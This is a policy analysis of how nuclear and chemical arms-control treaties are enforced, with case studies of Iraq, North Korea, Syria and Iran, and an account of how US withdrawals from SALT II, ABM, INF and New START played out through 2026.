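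Latin American governments compromised between the two rules in the Treaty of Tlatelolco of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons from their region. The treaty formally required every state in the region to ratify, and outside powers to accept related commitments, before it took effect. But any state could waive those conditions for itself. The treaty came into force in 1969 among the states that did so, while more cautious states waited. Cuba, the last of the 33, ratified in 2002. The test ban treaty has no such waiver. Its Article XIV only lets states that have ratified hold conferences on how to speed up the remaining ratifications, and these conferences cannot change the list of required states.

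## Who detects and punishes violations?

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention bind nearly every country, but members can still cheat. International inspectors look for violations, and the UN Security Council is supposed to deal with serious ones. The United States pays more towards this system than any other country and has supplied much of the intelligence and most of the military force behind it.

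### From inspectors to the Security Council

IAEA inspectors measure nuclear material, check seals and cameras, and compare what they find with what a government has declared. They report to the agency's Director General, who reports to a 35-country Board of Governors. According to Wasil and colleagues, 13 seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the full membership elects the other 22 for two-year terms. A simple majority of the Board can find a country in non-compliance, and no government has a veto.

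The Board can demand a remedy and withdraw technical help, but it has no stronger penalty of its own. It reports the country to the Security Council, which can order every UN member to apply sanctions or can authorise military action. Such a decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) can veto it.

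The chemical weapons system is similar. OPCW inspectors report to an Executive Council of 41 countries. The full membership can suspend a violator's rights and take serious cases to the UN. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member country, which has no right to refuse. No member has demanded one, probably in part because an inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser.

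### American money and intelligence

The OPCW's members owe it €80.0 million for 2026. The United States owes 22 percent of that, or €17.6 million, China 20.2 percent and Russia 2.1 percent, according to the OPCW's *Scale of Assessments for 2026* (2025). The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) lists a larger proposed budget for 2026 of €439.0 million, including €172.4 million for safeguards. The United States is the largest contributor, with a base rate of 25 percent, or roughly €110 million.

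A large contributor can disrupt the IAEA's work by paying late. The United States and China together account for 45 percent of the agency's budget, and both have increasingly paid late, according to The Korea Times' *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*. In June 2026 the Director General, Rafael Grossi, warned that the agency could not meet its legal obligations without significant payments soon. A member loses its vote only when it is more than two years behind on its payments.

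American support was also becoming less certain. Stricker's *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (2026) described limits on money for two leading nonproliferation agencies that the State Department had judged to advance American security. The United States' *Statement at the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025) backed an OPCW budget with no increase for inflation, which amounts to a cut.

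Other countries could in principle replace the money. Both organisations base their dues on the UN's scale, and China's share of that scale has risen from about 1 percent in 2000 to 20 percent. But in August 2026 Grossi said that the UN as a whole could not work effectively without American contributions and that no other major contributor was offering to cover them, according to TASS's *UN needs to rebuild trust with major donors*.

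American intelligence may be harder to replace. Inspectors have no spies, and for decades they had no satellite images of their own, so they relied on governments to tell them where to look for undeclared sites.

### Iraq, 1991 to 2003

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and admitted IAEA inspectors throughout the 1980s while secretly working on a nuclear bomb. The inspectors checked only the material Iraq had declared and missed the programme. It became known after an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991.

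In April 1991 the Security Council made the Gulf War ceasefire conditional on Iraq giving up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA took charge of the nuclear work, and a new UN commission, UNSCOM, handled the rest. Economic sanctions would continue until Iraq complied. The inspectors had the right to go anywhere, and American U-2 aircraft photographed sites for them. Iraq resisted from the start, and in September its forces trapped a team in a Baghdad car park for four days after the team found documents on the nuclear bomb programme.

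The inspectors nevertheless destroyed most of what Iraq had left. UNSCOM supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions, and in 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons. But the Security Council was dividing over sanctions. Russia, France and China wanted to ease them, while Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said in 1997 that the United States did not agree that they should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. This gave Saddam Hussein, Iraq's leader, little reason to cooperate further. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain began four days of bombing.

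In November 2002 the UN Security Council unanimously gave Iraq a final opportunity to comply. As American forces gathered nearby, Iraq let inspectors return within weeks. The inspectors found no stockpiles in almost four months and asked for more time. The United States could not win the Council's approval for an invasion but invaded anyway in March 2003. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stocks in 1991 and had never restarted its nuclear programme.

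Coercion had disarmed Iraq years before the 2003 invasion. American power was essential, because inspectors would not have had the access they did without Iraq's defeat in 1991, and the American military buildup in 2002 brought them back. But the United States then overrode the inspection system it had made possible and went to war over weapons that no longer existed.

### North Korea, 1992 to 2006

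North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not admit inspectors under it until 1992. It told them it had separated plutonium once, in 1990, and had produced about 90 grams, far too little for a bomb. The inspectors' samples indicated that it had separated plutonium several times. American satellite photographs then revealed two sites where it appeared to be hiding nuclear waste, and the IAEA's Board saw the photographs in February 1993. When the agency demanded access to the sites, North Korea refused and announced that it was leaving the treaty.

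The Board reported the case to the Security Council in April 1993. China opposed sanctions, so the Council only urged North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal, and China abstained even on that. In June, after talks with the United States, North Korea suspended the withdrawal one day before it was to take effect.

A second crisis followed in 1994, when North Korea removed spent reactor fuel from which it could extract more plutonium. The Clinton administration sought sanctions and considered bombing the site, but it expected a war to kill enormous numbers of people in South Korea, whose capital lay within range of North Korean artillery. In October the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its plutonium production, and IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze. In exchange, the United States promised to supply fuel oil, and an international consortium was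 to build two power reactors, with South Korea and Japan paying most of the cost.

The freeze held for eight years but collapsed in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and the consortium stopped the oil. North Korea expelled the inspectors and in January 2003 announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, arguing that it had used up all but one day of its notice period in 1993. The Board reported North Korea again, and the Council did nothing. The Council imposed sanctions, this time with China's vote, only after North Korea's first nuclear test on 9 October 2006.

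The International Atomic Energy Agency's samples and American photographs worked well for detecting North Korea's violations. The UN Security Council did not act until North Korea had a bomb. American coercion alone did not work either, because North Korea could retaliate. The most effective measure was a bargain that combined threats with payment, much of which was to come from American allies.

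### Syria's chemical weapons

Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention when its forces fired rockets containing sarin, a nerve agent, into suburbs of Damascus on 21 August 2013, killing hundreds. President Obama threatened air strikes. Britain's parliament voted against taking part, and Obama was struggling to win Congress's support when Russia proposed that Syria, its ally, give up its chemical weapons instead.

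American and Russian diplomats agreed on terms on 14 September, and Syria joined the convention. On 27 September the OPCW's Executive Council set a timetable, and a few hours later the Security Council made it binding. By June 2014 Syria had handed over the 1,300 tonnes of chemicals it had declared. Danish and Norwegian ships carried them away, and the United States neutralised about 600 tonnes of the most dangerous chemicals on one of its own ships.

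Syria had not declared all of its chemical weapons programme. In April 2017 a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people, and the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base. Investigators working for the UN and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government. Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate. After another attack a year later, in Douma, the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites connected with the programme. Reports of chemical attacks then became rare, although by then the government had also recaptured most of the area around Damascus and had less use for such attacks.

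With the Security Council blocked, other countries turned to the OPCW's full membership, where Russia has no veto. In 2018 members accepted a British proposal to let the organisation name the perpetrators of attacks in Syria. In 2021 they accepted a French proposal to suspend Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organisation. Neither measure persuaded President Assad to open his remaining sites. Inspectors began to get real cooperation only after rebels overthrew him in December 2024.

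The work was still unfinished in 2026. In Rev's transcript *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026), a speaker for the HALO Trust, a charity that clears mines and other explosives, told the Security Council that the new government was committed to destroying what remained. The speaker said inspectors first needed safe routes to the sites, and that conventional explosives might block those routes.

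Syria gave up most of its declared chemical arsenal in nine months because the United States threatened force and Russia, Syria's ally, pressured it. But the deal depended on the United States and Russia agreeing, and when they no longer did, Syria kept what it had hidden.

### Iran, 2002 to 2026

In 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, exposed secret nuclear work in Iran. IAEA inspectors investigated, and in February 2006 the agency's board voted to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China supported the report and later voted for several rounds of sanctions. The United States added heavier penalties on foreign banks and companies that did business with Iran. Iran kept enriching uranium, but in 2015 it agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit the work and accept wide inspections in exchange for relief from sanctions.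 Iran was keeping to the limits when the United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions. It began to exceed the limits in 2019.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had failed for years to explain nuclear material at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, both without Security Council authorisation. Vestnik Kavkaza's *Moscow, Tehran, Beijing name condition for IAEA operations resumption in Iran* reports that the agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety and that Iran enacted a law in July suspending cooperation.

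The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. Neither a ceasefire in April nor a memorandum signed in June had settled the conflict by early December, according to Albeu's *Guterres calls US attack on Iran a mistake*, and the American navy was still blockading Iranian ports.

The formal process continued during the war. On 10 June the Board demanded access to the bombed sites and an account of the enriched uranium, but it did not refer Iran to the Security Council, according to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026). Two weeks later, after the memorandum was signed, Grossi said that inspections would go ahead, as Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported. The inspections did not go ahead, and on 9 September the Board reported Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to 3, with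 eight abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against, and the Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China would probably veto any action, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

By November the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, and it did not know what had happened to about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. With further enrichment, that would be enough for about ten bombs. Murphy (2026) wrote in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that inspectors had visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr in the previous quarter. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran, Russia and China replied that inspections could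 resume only after the fighting and the threats had ended.

Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, set a further condition on 29 November, saying the agency could not demand access to attacked sites while it refused to condemn the attacks, according to Savage Minds' *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff*. Iran was still a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty in early December, although its parliament had registered bills to withdraw, according to TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*.

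Two decades of resolutions had not stopped Iran from enriching uranium. Murphy reports that the bombing of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to have been operating. But it also ended the inspections from which other governments had learned how much enriched uranium Iran had and where it was. Whether Iran is now further from a bomb depends largely on what happened to the missing 440 kilograms of enriched uranium.

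### Threats that deter

In these cases, American pressure rarely stopped a government determined to keep its weapons. But threats that work leave little evidence, a problem Nicholas Miller examined in a 2014 article, *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*.

Suppose twenty governments consider building nuclear weapons. Fifteen depend heavily on American trade or protection and drop the idea because they expect to lose both. The other five go ahead and continue despite sanctions. Anyone who counted only the sanctions Washington imposed would find five failures and miss the fifteen programmes that the threat of sanctions had stopped.

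Miller's test relied on a change in American law. In 1976 and 1977 Congress required the government to cut off aid to countries that traded in the technology for making bomb material without accepting full safeguards, which made the threat of sanctions much more believable. If the threat worked, countries that depended on the United States should have become less likely to start weapons programmes afterwards. Miller tested this with statistics on nuclear programmes around the world from 1950 to 2000, a new dataset of American sanctions, and histories of the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes.

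Since the late 1970s, the governments that started nuclear weapons programmes have had few ties to the United States, and sanctions have seldom made them stop. Pakistan, for example, lost American aid in the late 1970s and built the bomb anyway. States that depended on the United States were deterred from starting.

The pattern could also have arisen because allies under American protection have less need of a bomb, or because suppliers of nuclear technology tightened their export rules in the same decade. American protection is less of a problem for Miller's argument than it seems, because it was also available before 1976. The effect of the tighter export rules is harder to separate from that of the new laws, and the United States was behind many of those rules too. The study makes a good case that American threats prevented some nuclear programmes, but it offers less guidance on how to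 deal with a country like North Korea.

### Inspections that look like spying

American pressure can also make a government less willing to admit inspectors. Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. The obstruction kept inspectors from reassuring other governments that Iraq had disarmed, which contributed to the 2003 war.

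Iraq had reason to suspect that UNSCOM served American intelligence. Governments had lent the commission most of its staff, and the United States used its work as cover to eavesdrop on Saddam's security services, as American officials acknowledged in 1999. The CIA also backed a failed coup in 1996. When the Security Council replaced UNSCOM at the end of 1999, it made the new inspectors UN employees to protect them from similar suspicion.

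Fear of a coup explains only part of Iraq's behaviour. In the early years Iraq was hiding weapons and a biological weapons programme. Saddam also told American interrogators after his capture that he had not wanted Iran to see how weak Iraq had become. This was also a fear of what inspections would reveal, but it concerned Iran, and Washington could have done little about it.

Iran makes a similar complaint today. According to Savage Minds, Iran accuses Grossi of passing sensitive information to the United States and Israel, and argues that demands for wartime inspections are an attempt to gather intelligence for more attacks. The complaint may be an excuse, since Iran has an obvious motive to conceal its uranium. But the United States and Israel did bomb sites that inspectors had been visiting, and American officials have threatened to do so again. A government in that position would have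 reason to keep inspectors out even if it were not building a bomb.

### Violations by the United States

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States had to destroy its chemical weapons by April 2007. Members extended the deadline to April 2012, the latest date the convention allowed. The United States had declared nearly 28,000 tonnes, and when the final deadline passed it still had about a tenth of that. It destroyed the last of these weapons, a rocket in Kentucky, on 7 July 2023, eleven years late.

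The destruction was delayed because people living near the storage sites objected to incinerators, Congress barred the Army from moving the weapons between states, and the Army had to develop another method at two sites. The delay was not an attempt to keep the weapons, and inspectors watched the destruction throughout. Russia, which had declared a larger stock, also missed the deadline and finished in 2017.

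In December 2011, before the 2012 deadline passed, the other members voted 101 to 1 to let the late countries continue if they published plans, reported regularly on their progress and accepted visits. Iran cast the only vote against, arguing that the United States was violating the convention. The decision imposed no penalty and made no finding of non-compliance.

This leniency was sensible because the effort was open and largely finished, and punishment would not have destroyed the weapons any faster. Syria, by contrast, had hidden weapons and used them, and it lost its voting rights in 2021. But the members also had few alternatives, because the United States could have vetoed any action in the Security Council and was the organisation's largest contributor.

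In 2002 the United States used its position to campaign for the removal of the OPCW's first Director-General, José Bustani, and threatened to withhold its dues. American officials accused him of mismanagement. Bustani had also been trying to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have sent OPCW inspectors there while the Bush administration was making its case for war. Members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstaining, and an international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful.

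The United States has protected Israel in the same way. When IAEA members rejected Israel's credentials in 1982, a year after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor, the United States stopped taking part in the agency and paying its dues until it received assurances about Israel's place there. A House spending bill for 2026 would still withhold IAEA funds if the Secretary of State finds that the agency is denying Israel its right to participate, according to FMEP's *FY26 House NSRP (bill formerly known as SFOPS)*.

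The same limits on enforcement apply to the US attacks on Iran. Whatever other governments think of the attacks' legality, the United States can veto any Security Council resolution against itself, as can the other permanent members. No party to the treaties has found another way to penalise it.

### Coercion by other states

Other governments have imposed economic penalties. The European Union, which had been buying about a fifth of Iran's oil exports, stopped buying Iranian oil in 2012. In September 2025 Britain, France and Germany restored the UN sanctions on Iran through a procedure in the 2015 deal that no veto could block. The United States had tried to use the same procedure in 2020, but most Security Council members said it had lost that right by leaving the deal. The European measures still relied partly on the United States. American sanctions imposed alongside the oil embargo threatened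 to shut foreign banks out of the dollar system, and they did much of the economic damage.

China has more economic power over North Korea than the United States does, because it accounts for most of North Korea's foreign trade. It voted for sanctions in 2006 and for much harsher ones in 2017, but it has never pressed hard enough to risk North Korea's collapse. Russia used its influence to bring Syria into the Chemical Weapons Convention, then protected Syria from the consequences of violating it with its Security Council veto. Both countries could coerce governments that the United States could not easily influence, but they did so only when it suited their wider interests.

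The United States has supplied most of the military force, but not all of it. Israel destroyed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007, and it fought Iran alone for nine days in June 2025 before American bombers joined. Israel, which is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, was acting for its own security. Britain and France have used force alongside the United States. A threat of force has twice opened a defiant country to inspectors, in Iraq in 2002 and in Syria in 2013. The United States made both threats, and no other state or group was prepared to make them alone.

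## What happens to a treaty when the United States leaves it

Between 1986 and 2026 the United States abandoned, left or let lapse four nuclear agreements with Moscow: SALT II, the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and New START. What Washington and Moscow did before and after each agreement ended suggests that neither critics nor defenders of the US decisions can explain all four. Critics say the agreements collapsed because the United States gave them up, while defenders say it gave them up because they had already failed, usually through Soviet or Russian cheating.

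### SALT II

President Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. It capped each side's long-range missile launchers and bombers at 2,400, falling to 2,250, with lower limits on those that carried several warheads or cruise missiles. The Senate never voted on the treaty, because Carter asked it in January 1980 to postpone the debate. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* nevertheless mentions the Senate's refusal to ratify it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

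SALT II therefore never had legal force, but both governments said they would respect its limits as long as the other did. As a candidate, Ronald Reagan had called the treaty fatally flawed, but as president he kept to its limits. In 1985 he ordered the Navy to dismantle an old missile submarine because a new one would have put the United States over a limit. In May 1986 he announced that the SALT limits would no longer guide American decisions, citing Soviet violations such as the SS-25 missile. That November the Air Force equipped one more B-52 bomber with cruise missiles, putting the United States over a limit.

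Moscow protested but said it would keep to the limits for the time being. In 1979 the United States had declared 2,283 launchers and bombers and the Soviet Union 2,504. The lists they exchanged for START I gave totals of 2,246 and 2,500 as of September 1990. The counting rules differed, but neither side had raced to build more launchers. The Soviet Union never made the cut to 2,250 that the treaty would have required.

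Neither explanation fits SALT II well. The Soviet violations had not destroyed the main limits, and the American exit did not set off a build-up. The limits had been easy to keep because both sides could still add warheads, and by 1986 Gorbachev wanted new agreements. A Soviet leader with more money and less interest in a deal might have responded differently.

### The ABM Treaty and START II

The ABM Treaty is the clearest example of a treaty that ended because the United States left. President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice in December 2001. Perkovich explains in *No Losers* that American officials wanted to be free to build defences against missiles from Iran, North Korea and similar states, and that Russia was complying with the treaty. President Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security.

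On 14 June 2002, the day after the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty took effect, Russia declared that it had no further obligations under START II, which the American and Russian presidents had signed in January 1993. START II would have cut each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 long-range warheads and banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead, including Russia's heaviest missile, the SS-18.

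The Senate had approved START II in 1996, but the Russian parliament did not approve it until 2000, and then only with conditions. The Senate had to accept several 1997 agreements, some of them about missile defence, before the treaty could take effect, and Russia could leave START II if the United States left the ABM Treaty. The Senate never voted on the 1997 agreements, so START II had been stalled for two years by the time Russia gave it up.

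Both arsenals still kept shrinking. In May 2002 Bush and Putin signed the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, which limited each side to 2,200 deployed warheads by the end of 2012. The treaty added no verification measures (Liang and Kimball, 2026, *New START on the Brink*), but START I's inspections continued until 2009. At the end of 2001 each side had between 5,500 and 6,000 warheads under START I's counting rules. In February 2011, under New START's different rules, the United States declared 1,800 and Russia 1,537.

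The lasting loss was the ban on land-based missiles with several warheads. Russia began fielding a new missile of this type, the Yars, in about 2010, and still has SS-18s on duty, which can carry ten warheads each.

There is disagreement about how far the American withdrawal led Russia to develop its newest weapons. In March 2018 Putin presented several of them as a response to the withdrawal, including the heavy Sarmat missile, the Avangard glide vehicle, the Burevestnik nuclear-powered cruise missile and the Poseidon nuclear-powered torpedo. *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control* (Fella, Mayhew and Selezneva, 2025) cites Russian experts who also describe Russia's new weapons as a response to American missile defence. The designs partly support this, since a torpedo or a low-flying missile with almost unlimited range could avoid interceptors built to hit warheads in space.

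But some of the work is older than the withdrawal. Soviet engineers began developing a glide vehicle in the 1980s in response to Reagan's plans for space-based defences. Russia also needed to replace the SS-18, which was made in Ukraine. The United States has deployed only 44 interceptors of the kind Bush wanted, fewer than the 100 that the ABM Treaty allowed, although the treaty would have forbidden a defence of the whole country.

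Forty-four interceptors could not stop an attack by more than a thousand warheads. Russian planners were probably more worried about what the United States might build later without a treaty to limit it. Golden Dome, President Trump's plan for interceptors on the ground and in space, has given them more reason to worry. Putin and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, called the plan a threat to strategic stability in May 2026, according to Gulf Today's *Xi and Putin condemn America's irresponsible N-policy at summit* (2026). The withdrawal probably gave the Russian programmes more money and priority, but it does not explain all of them.

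### The INF Treaty

By the time the United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, Russia had been breaking it for years with a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729. American officials explained in 2018 how Russia had disguised the tests. The treaty let a country test a missile meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land, at any range. Russia fired the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, and then from a mobile launcher to less than 500. Each kind of test could pass as legal, but together they allowed Russia to develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

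The United States made the accusation public in 2014, and Russia had begun deploying the missile by early 2017. Moscow said the missile's range was only 480 kilometres. It also accused the United States of cheating, saying that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire cruise missiles. NATO governments backed the American finding in December 2018. Washington gave notice in February 2019, Russia immediately suspended its own participation, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

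American officials also wanted to match China, which had never been a party and had built a large force of such missiles. Perkovich suggests that a party to a treaty becomes more interested in cheating or leaving when the military balance shifts against it. Russia also resented limits that its neighbours did not share, so by 2019 both parties had their own reasons to leave the treaty.

Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile, using a launcher of the same family as those in Romania. Putin offered a moratorium under which Russia would not deploy intermediate-range missiles on land unless the United States did. NATO dismissed the offer because Russia had already deployed the 9M729. In 2024 the US Army took a launcher for such missiles to the Philippines and announced plans to station others in Germany. That November, Russia fired a new intermediate-range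 missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. In August 2025 the Russian foreign ministry announced the end of the moratorium, blaming American deployments. An Oreshnik battalion went on duty in Belarus that December, according to *Nuclear Arsenal of Russia*.

Russia violated the INF Treaty years before the United States withdrew, so this treaty fits the defenders' explanation best. But it had not stopped working entirely, because it still kept the United States from fielding the missiles it banned and gave Russia a reason to hide what it was doing. TWZ's *What The Sunset Of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean* notes that the American exit has already affected which new missiles both countries develop and field.

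### New START

Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed New START in 2010. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, whether deployed or not. Each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year. Inspectors could count the warheads actually mounted on a missile, whereas under START I each missile type was assigned a standard number. Each bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry.

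The United States and Russia both met New START's limits by the February 2018 deadline. The treaty allowed a single extension of up to five years, and Presidents Biden and Putin extended the treaty in 2021, two days before it would have expired.

Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. In August 2022 Russia closed its sites to inspectors. TASS's *FACTBOX* (2026) reports Moscow's explanation that Western flight bans, visa problems and obstacles to payment kept Russian inspectors from working in the United States. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation. He said Russia could not admit American inspectors while the United States and its allies sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). Russia stopped sending data on its forces, and the United States then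 did the same.

The United States called the suspension a violation because New START contains no right to suspend. Fella and colleagues explain that Russia relied on the general rules in the Vienna Convention, which allow suspension if the other party has seriously broken the treaty. Russia had complained that the United States was over the treaty's limit on launchers and bombers. *The New START Treaty* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, puts the excess at 101, mainly because the United States had stopped counting 56 submarine launch tubes and 41 bombers that it had converted to other uses. But Russia was already making this complaint in 2018 and still agreed to extend the treaty in 2021, so it is unlikely to have been the main reason for the suspension.

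Russia said it would continue to respect the numerical limits. Its last declaration, for September 2022, listed 1,549 warheads, one below the ceiling. The United States had 1,419 on the same date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Liang and Kimball quote the State Department's judgement that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit "by a small number" for parts of 2024. The department was also highly confident that Russia had not carried out any large-scale activity above the limits. American intelligence reached these conclusions without inspections, which would have given more certainty.

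In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's central limits for one more year if the United States did too, but without inspections. Trump told a reporter that it sounded like a good idea. His government never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

The United States did not withdraw from New START. It turned down Putin's offer of an informal promise to keep to the treaty's numerical limits, but accepting would not have prolonged the treaty, which allowed no second extension. Trump called the treaty badly negotiated and "grossly violated" and said he wanted a better one. Secretary of State Marco Rubio, quoted by NIPP (2026), a think tank near Washington, argued that Russia had stopped carrying out the treaty in 2023. Rubio also said that real arms control now had to include China, whose stockpile was growing fast. DiNanno, the State Department's arms control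 chief, objected that New START left out Russia's short-range nuclear weapons, which greatly outnumber American ones.

Russia said that it regretted New START's expiry and was open to talks, but that a wider treaty would also have to cover Britain and France. China refused to join. Its disarmament ambassador said that the United States and Russia had to cut their arsenals first, and urged Washington to accept Putin's offer (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*).

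New START supports both explanations, one through its verification and the other through its limits. Russia had ended the verification three years before the treaty expired, as Rubio said. But the limits were still holding, apart from a possible small excess, and Russia had offered to continue them. The American objections about China and short-range weapons were stronger reasons to want a different treaty than to refuse to keep the limits for one more year. Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the American negotiators, told senators that the extra year would not interfere with preparations to counter China.

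### After February 2026

Gottemoeller disputes the many reports that New START's expiry left the two arsenals without limits for the first time since 1972, a disagreement that Lewis and Stein (2026) acknowledge in *(Just Like) New START is Over*. The SALT I freeze on launchers ran out in 1977, SALT II never became law, and START I took effect only in 1994. The ABM Treaty was in force throughout that period, but it limited missile defences rather than offensive weapons. The earlier gap is a mixed precedent because launcher numbers barely changed while both sides added thousands of warheads.

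In early February, American and Russian officials in Abu Dhabi discussed an informal six-month freeze, as the Kremlin's spokesman confirmed. TWZ reported that the White House press secretary, asked whether there was a temporary agreement, replied "Not to my knowledge." Lewis and Stein thought such a deal would mean little without inspections or agreed definitions, since each side could decide for itself what counted as a deployed weapon. The two governments did agree to restore a high-level military channel that had lapsed in 2021.

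On 11 February Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would keep to the limits only as long as the United States did. The Trump administration made no matching promise, and DiNanno pointed out that the United States had stored warheads it could deploy if the President chose.

The United States and Russia could both deploy more warheads without building new ones. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could load several hundred warheads onto its bombers within days or weeks. Adding 400 to 500 to its submarines would take many months, and doubling the 400 on its land-based missiles would probably take years. Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles, 200 to 300 to its submarines and hundreds to its bombers. If both countries added as many as they could, their deployed arsenals would nearly double.

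There is little public evidence that either has begun. Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported on 10 February that the US Navy had started putting more missiles on some submarines. This was probably premature, because the extra missiles would need launch tubes that the Navy had disabled under New START, and Congress had funded reopening them only after 1 March. ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) cites independent 2026 estimates of about 1,770 deployed warheads on each side. This is above New START's ceiling, but the estimates include bombs stored at air bases, while the treaty counted only one warhead per bomber.

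Outsiders will also find it harder to notice a change, because neither government has to report its numbers. Satellite images can show a missile silo, but not how many warheads are on the missile inside. In August, Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov blamed the United States for the loss of predictability, according to TASS's *Russia open to dialogue on stabilizing strategic stability*. He said Russia remained open to talks, but only as part of a general repair of relations. During the Cold War, the two governments usually negotiated about nuclear weapons separately from their other disputes.

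### The Shenzhen declaration

Trump continued to seek a three-way agreement. After visiting Beijing in May 2026, he said Xi had responded very positively to the idea of "denuclearization", but China's account of the meeting did not mention nuclear arms control. An American official said Washington had sent Russia and China detailed proposals on first steps. According to *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (Davenport, 2026), diplomats could not confirm that a written proposal existed.

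On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen, China, the first meeting of the leaders of the three largest nuclear powers. In a joint declaration, they said that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The declaration set no limits on weapons, gave no date for the dialogue and did not mention negotiations on reductions, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with it.

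Ozimek (2026), in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*, traces the sentence on nuclear war to Reagan's 1984 State of the Union address and his joint statement with Gorbachev in Geneva in November 1985. All five nuclear powers in the Non-Proliferation Treaty repeated it in the *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (White House, 2022). Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later and suspended New START the following year.

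Fella and colleagues are more hopeful about such declarations, because the Geneva summit also began the work that led to the INF Treaty. But Reagan and Gorbachev were already negotiating over particular missiles, and both had large arsenals to trade. China has little reason to accept limits now. It has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, including retired ones, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026). A cap at present levels would keep China far behind, and equal ceilings would either require enormous cuts by the other two or let China build far more.

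### Treaties that either side could end

The ABM and INF treaties had only two sides, so Russian withdrawal would have ended them just as American withdrawal did. These cases therefore cannot show that the United States matters more than Russia.

Counting withdrawals also exaggerates the American role. Perkovich observes that Russia has tended to cheat on agreements while the United States has withdrawn from them. A government that can break a treaty secretly doesn't need to give notice, and can let the other side take the blame for ending it. Perkovich thinks that the United States leaves openly because it believes it is powerful enough to avoid serious consequences, and that many countries now doubt its word as a result.

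Two agreements with many members allow a fairer comparison, because one member's departure did not legally end them. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in 1990, led to the destruction of more than 50,000 tanks, artillery pieces and other heavy weapons. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and left in November 2023, and the United States and its NATO allies then suspended theirs. The United States was first to leave the Open Skies Treaty, in November 2020, citing Russian violations. Russia asked the remaining members to promise not to share photographs from their flights with the United States, did not get the assurances it wanted, and left in December 2021.

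The other members still belong to the Open Skies Treaty, much as the Mine Ban Treaty has outlasted five withdrawals. But the main purpose of Open Skies was to let Russia and the NATO countries watch each other's forces, and Fella and colleagues describe it as effectively defunct. The treaty on conventional forces also lost its purpose when Russia left. The remaining members of each treaty could keep it in force among themselves, but they could not replace the rival whose forces it had covered.

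## Existing AI agreements and the US position on them

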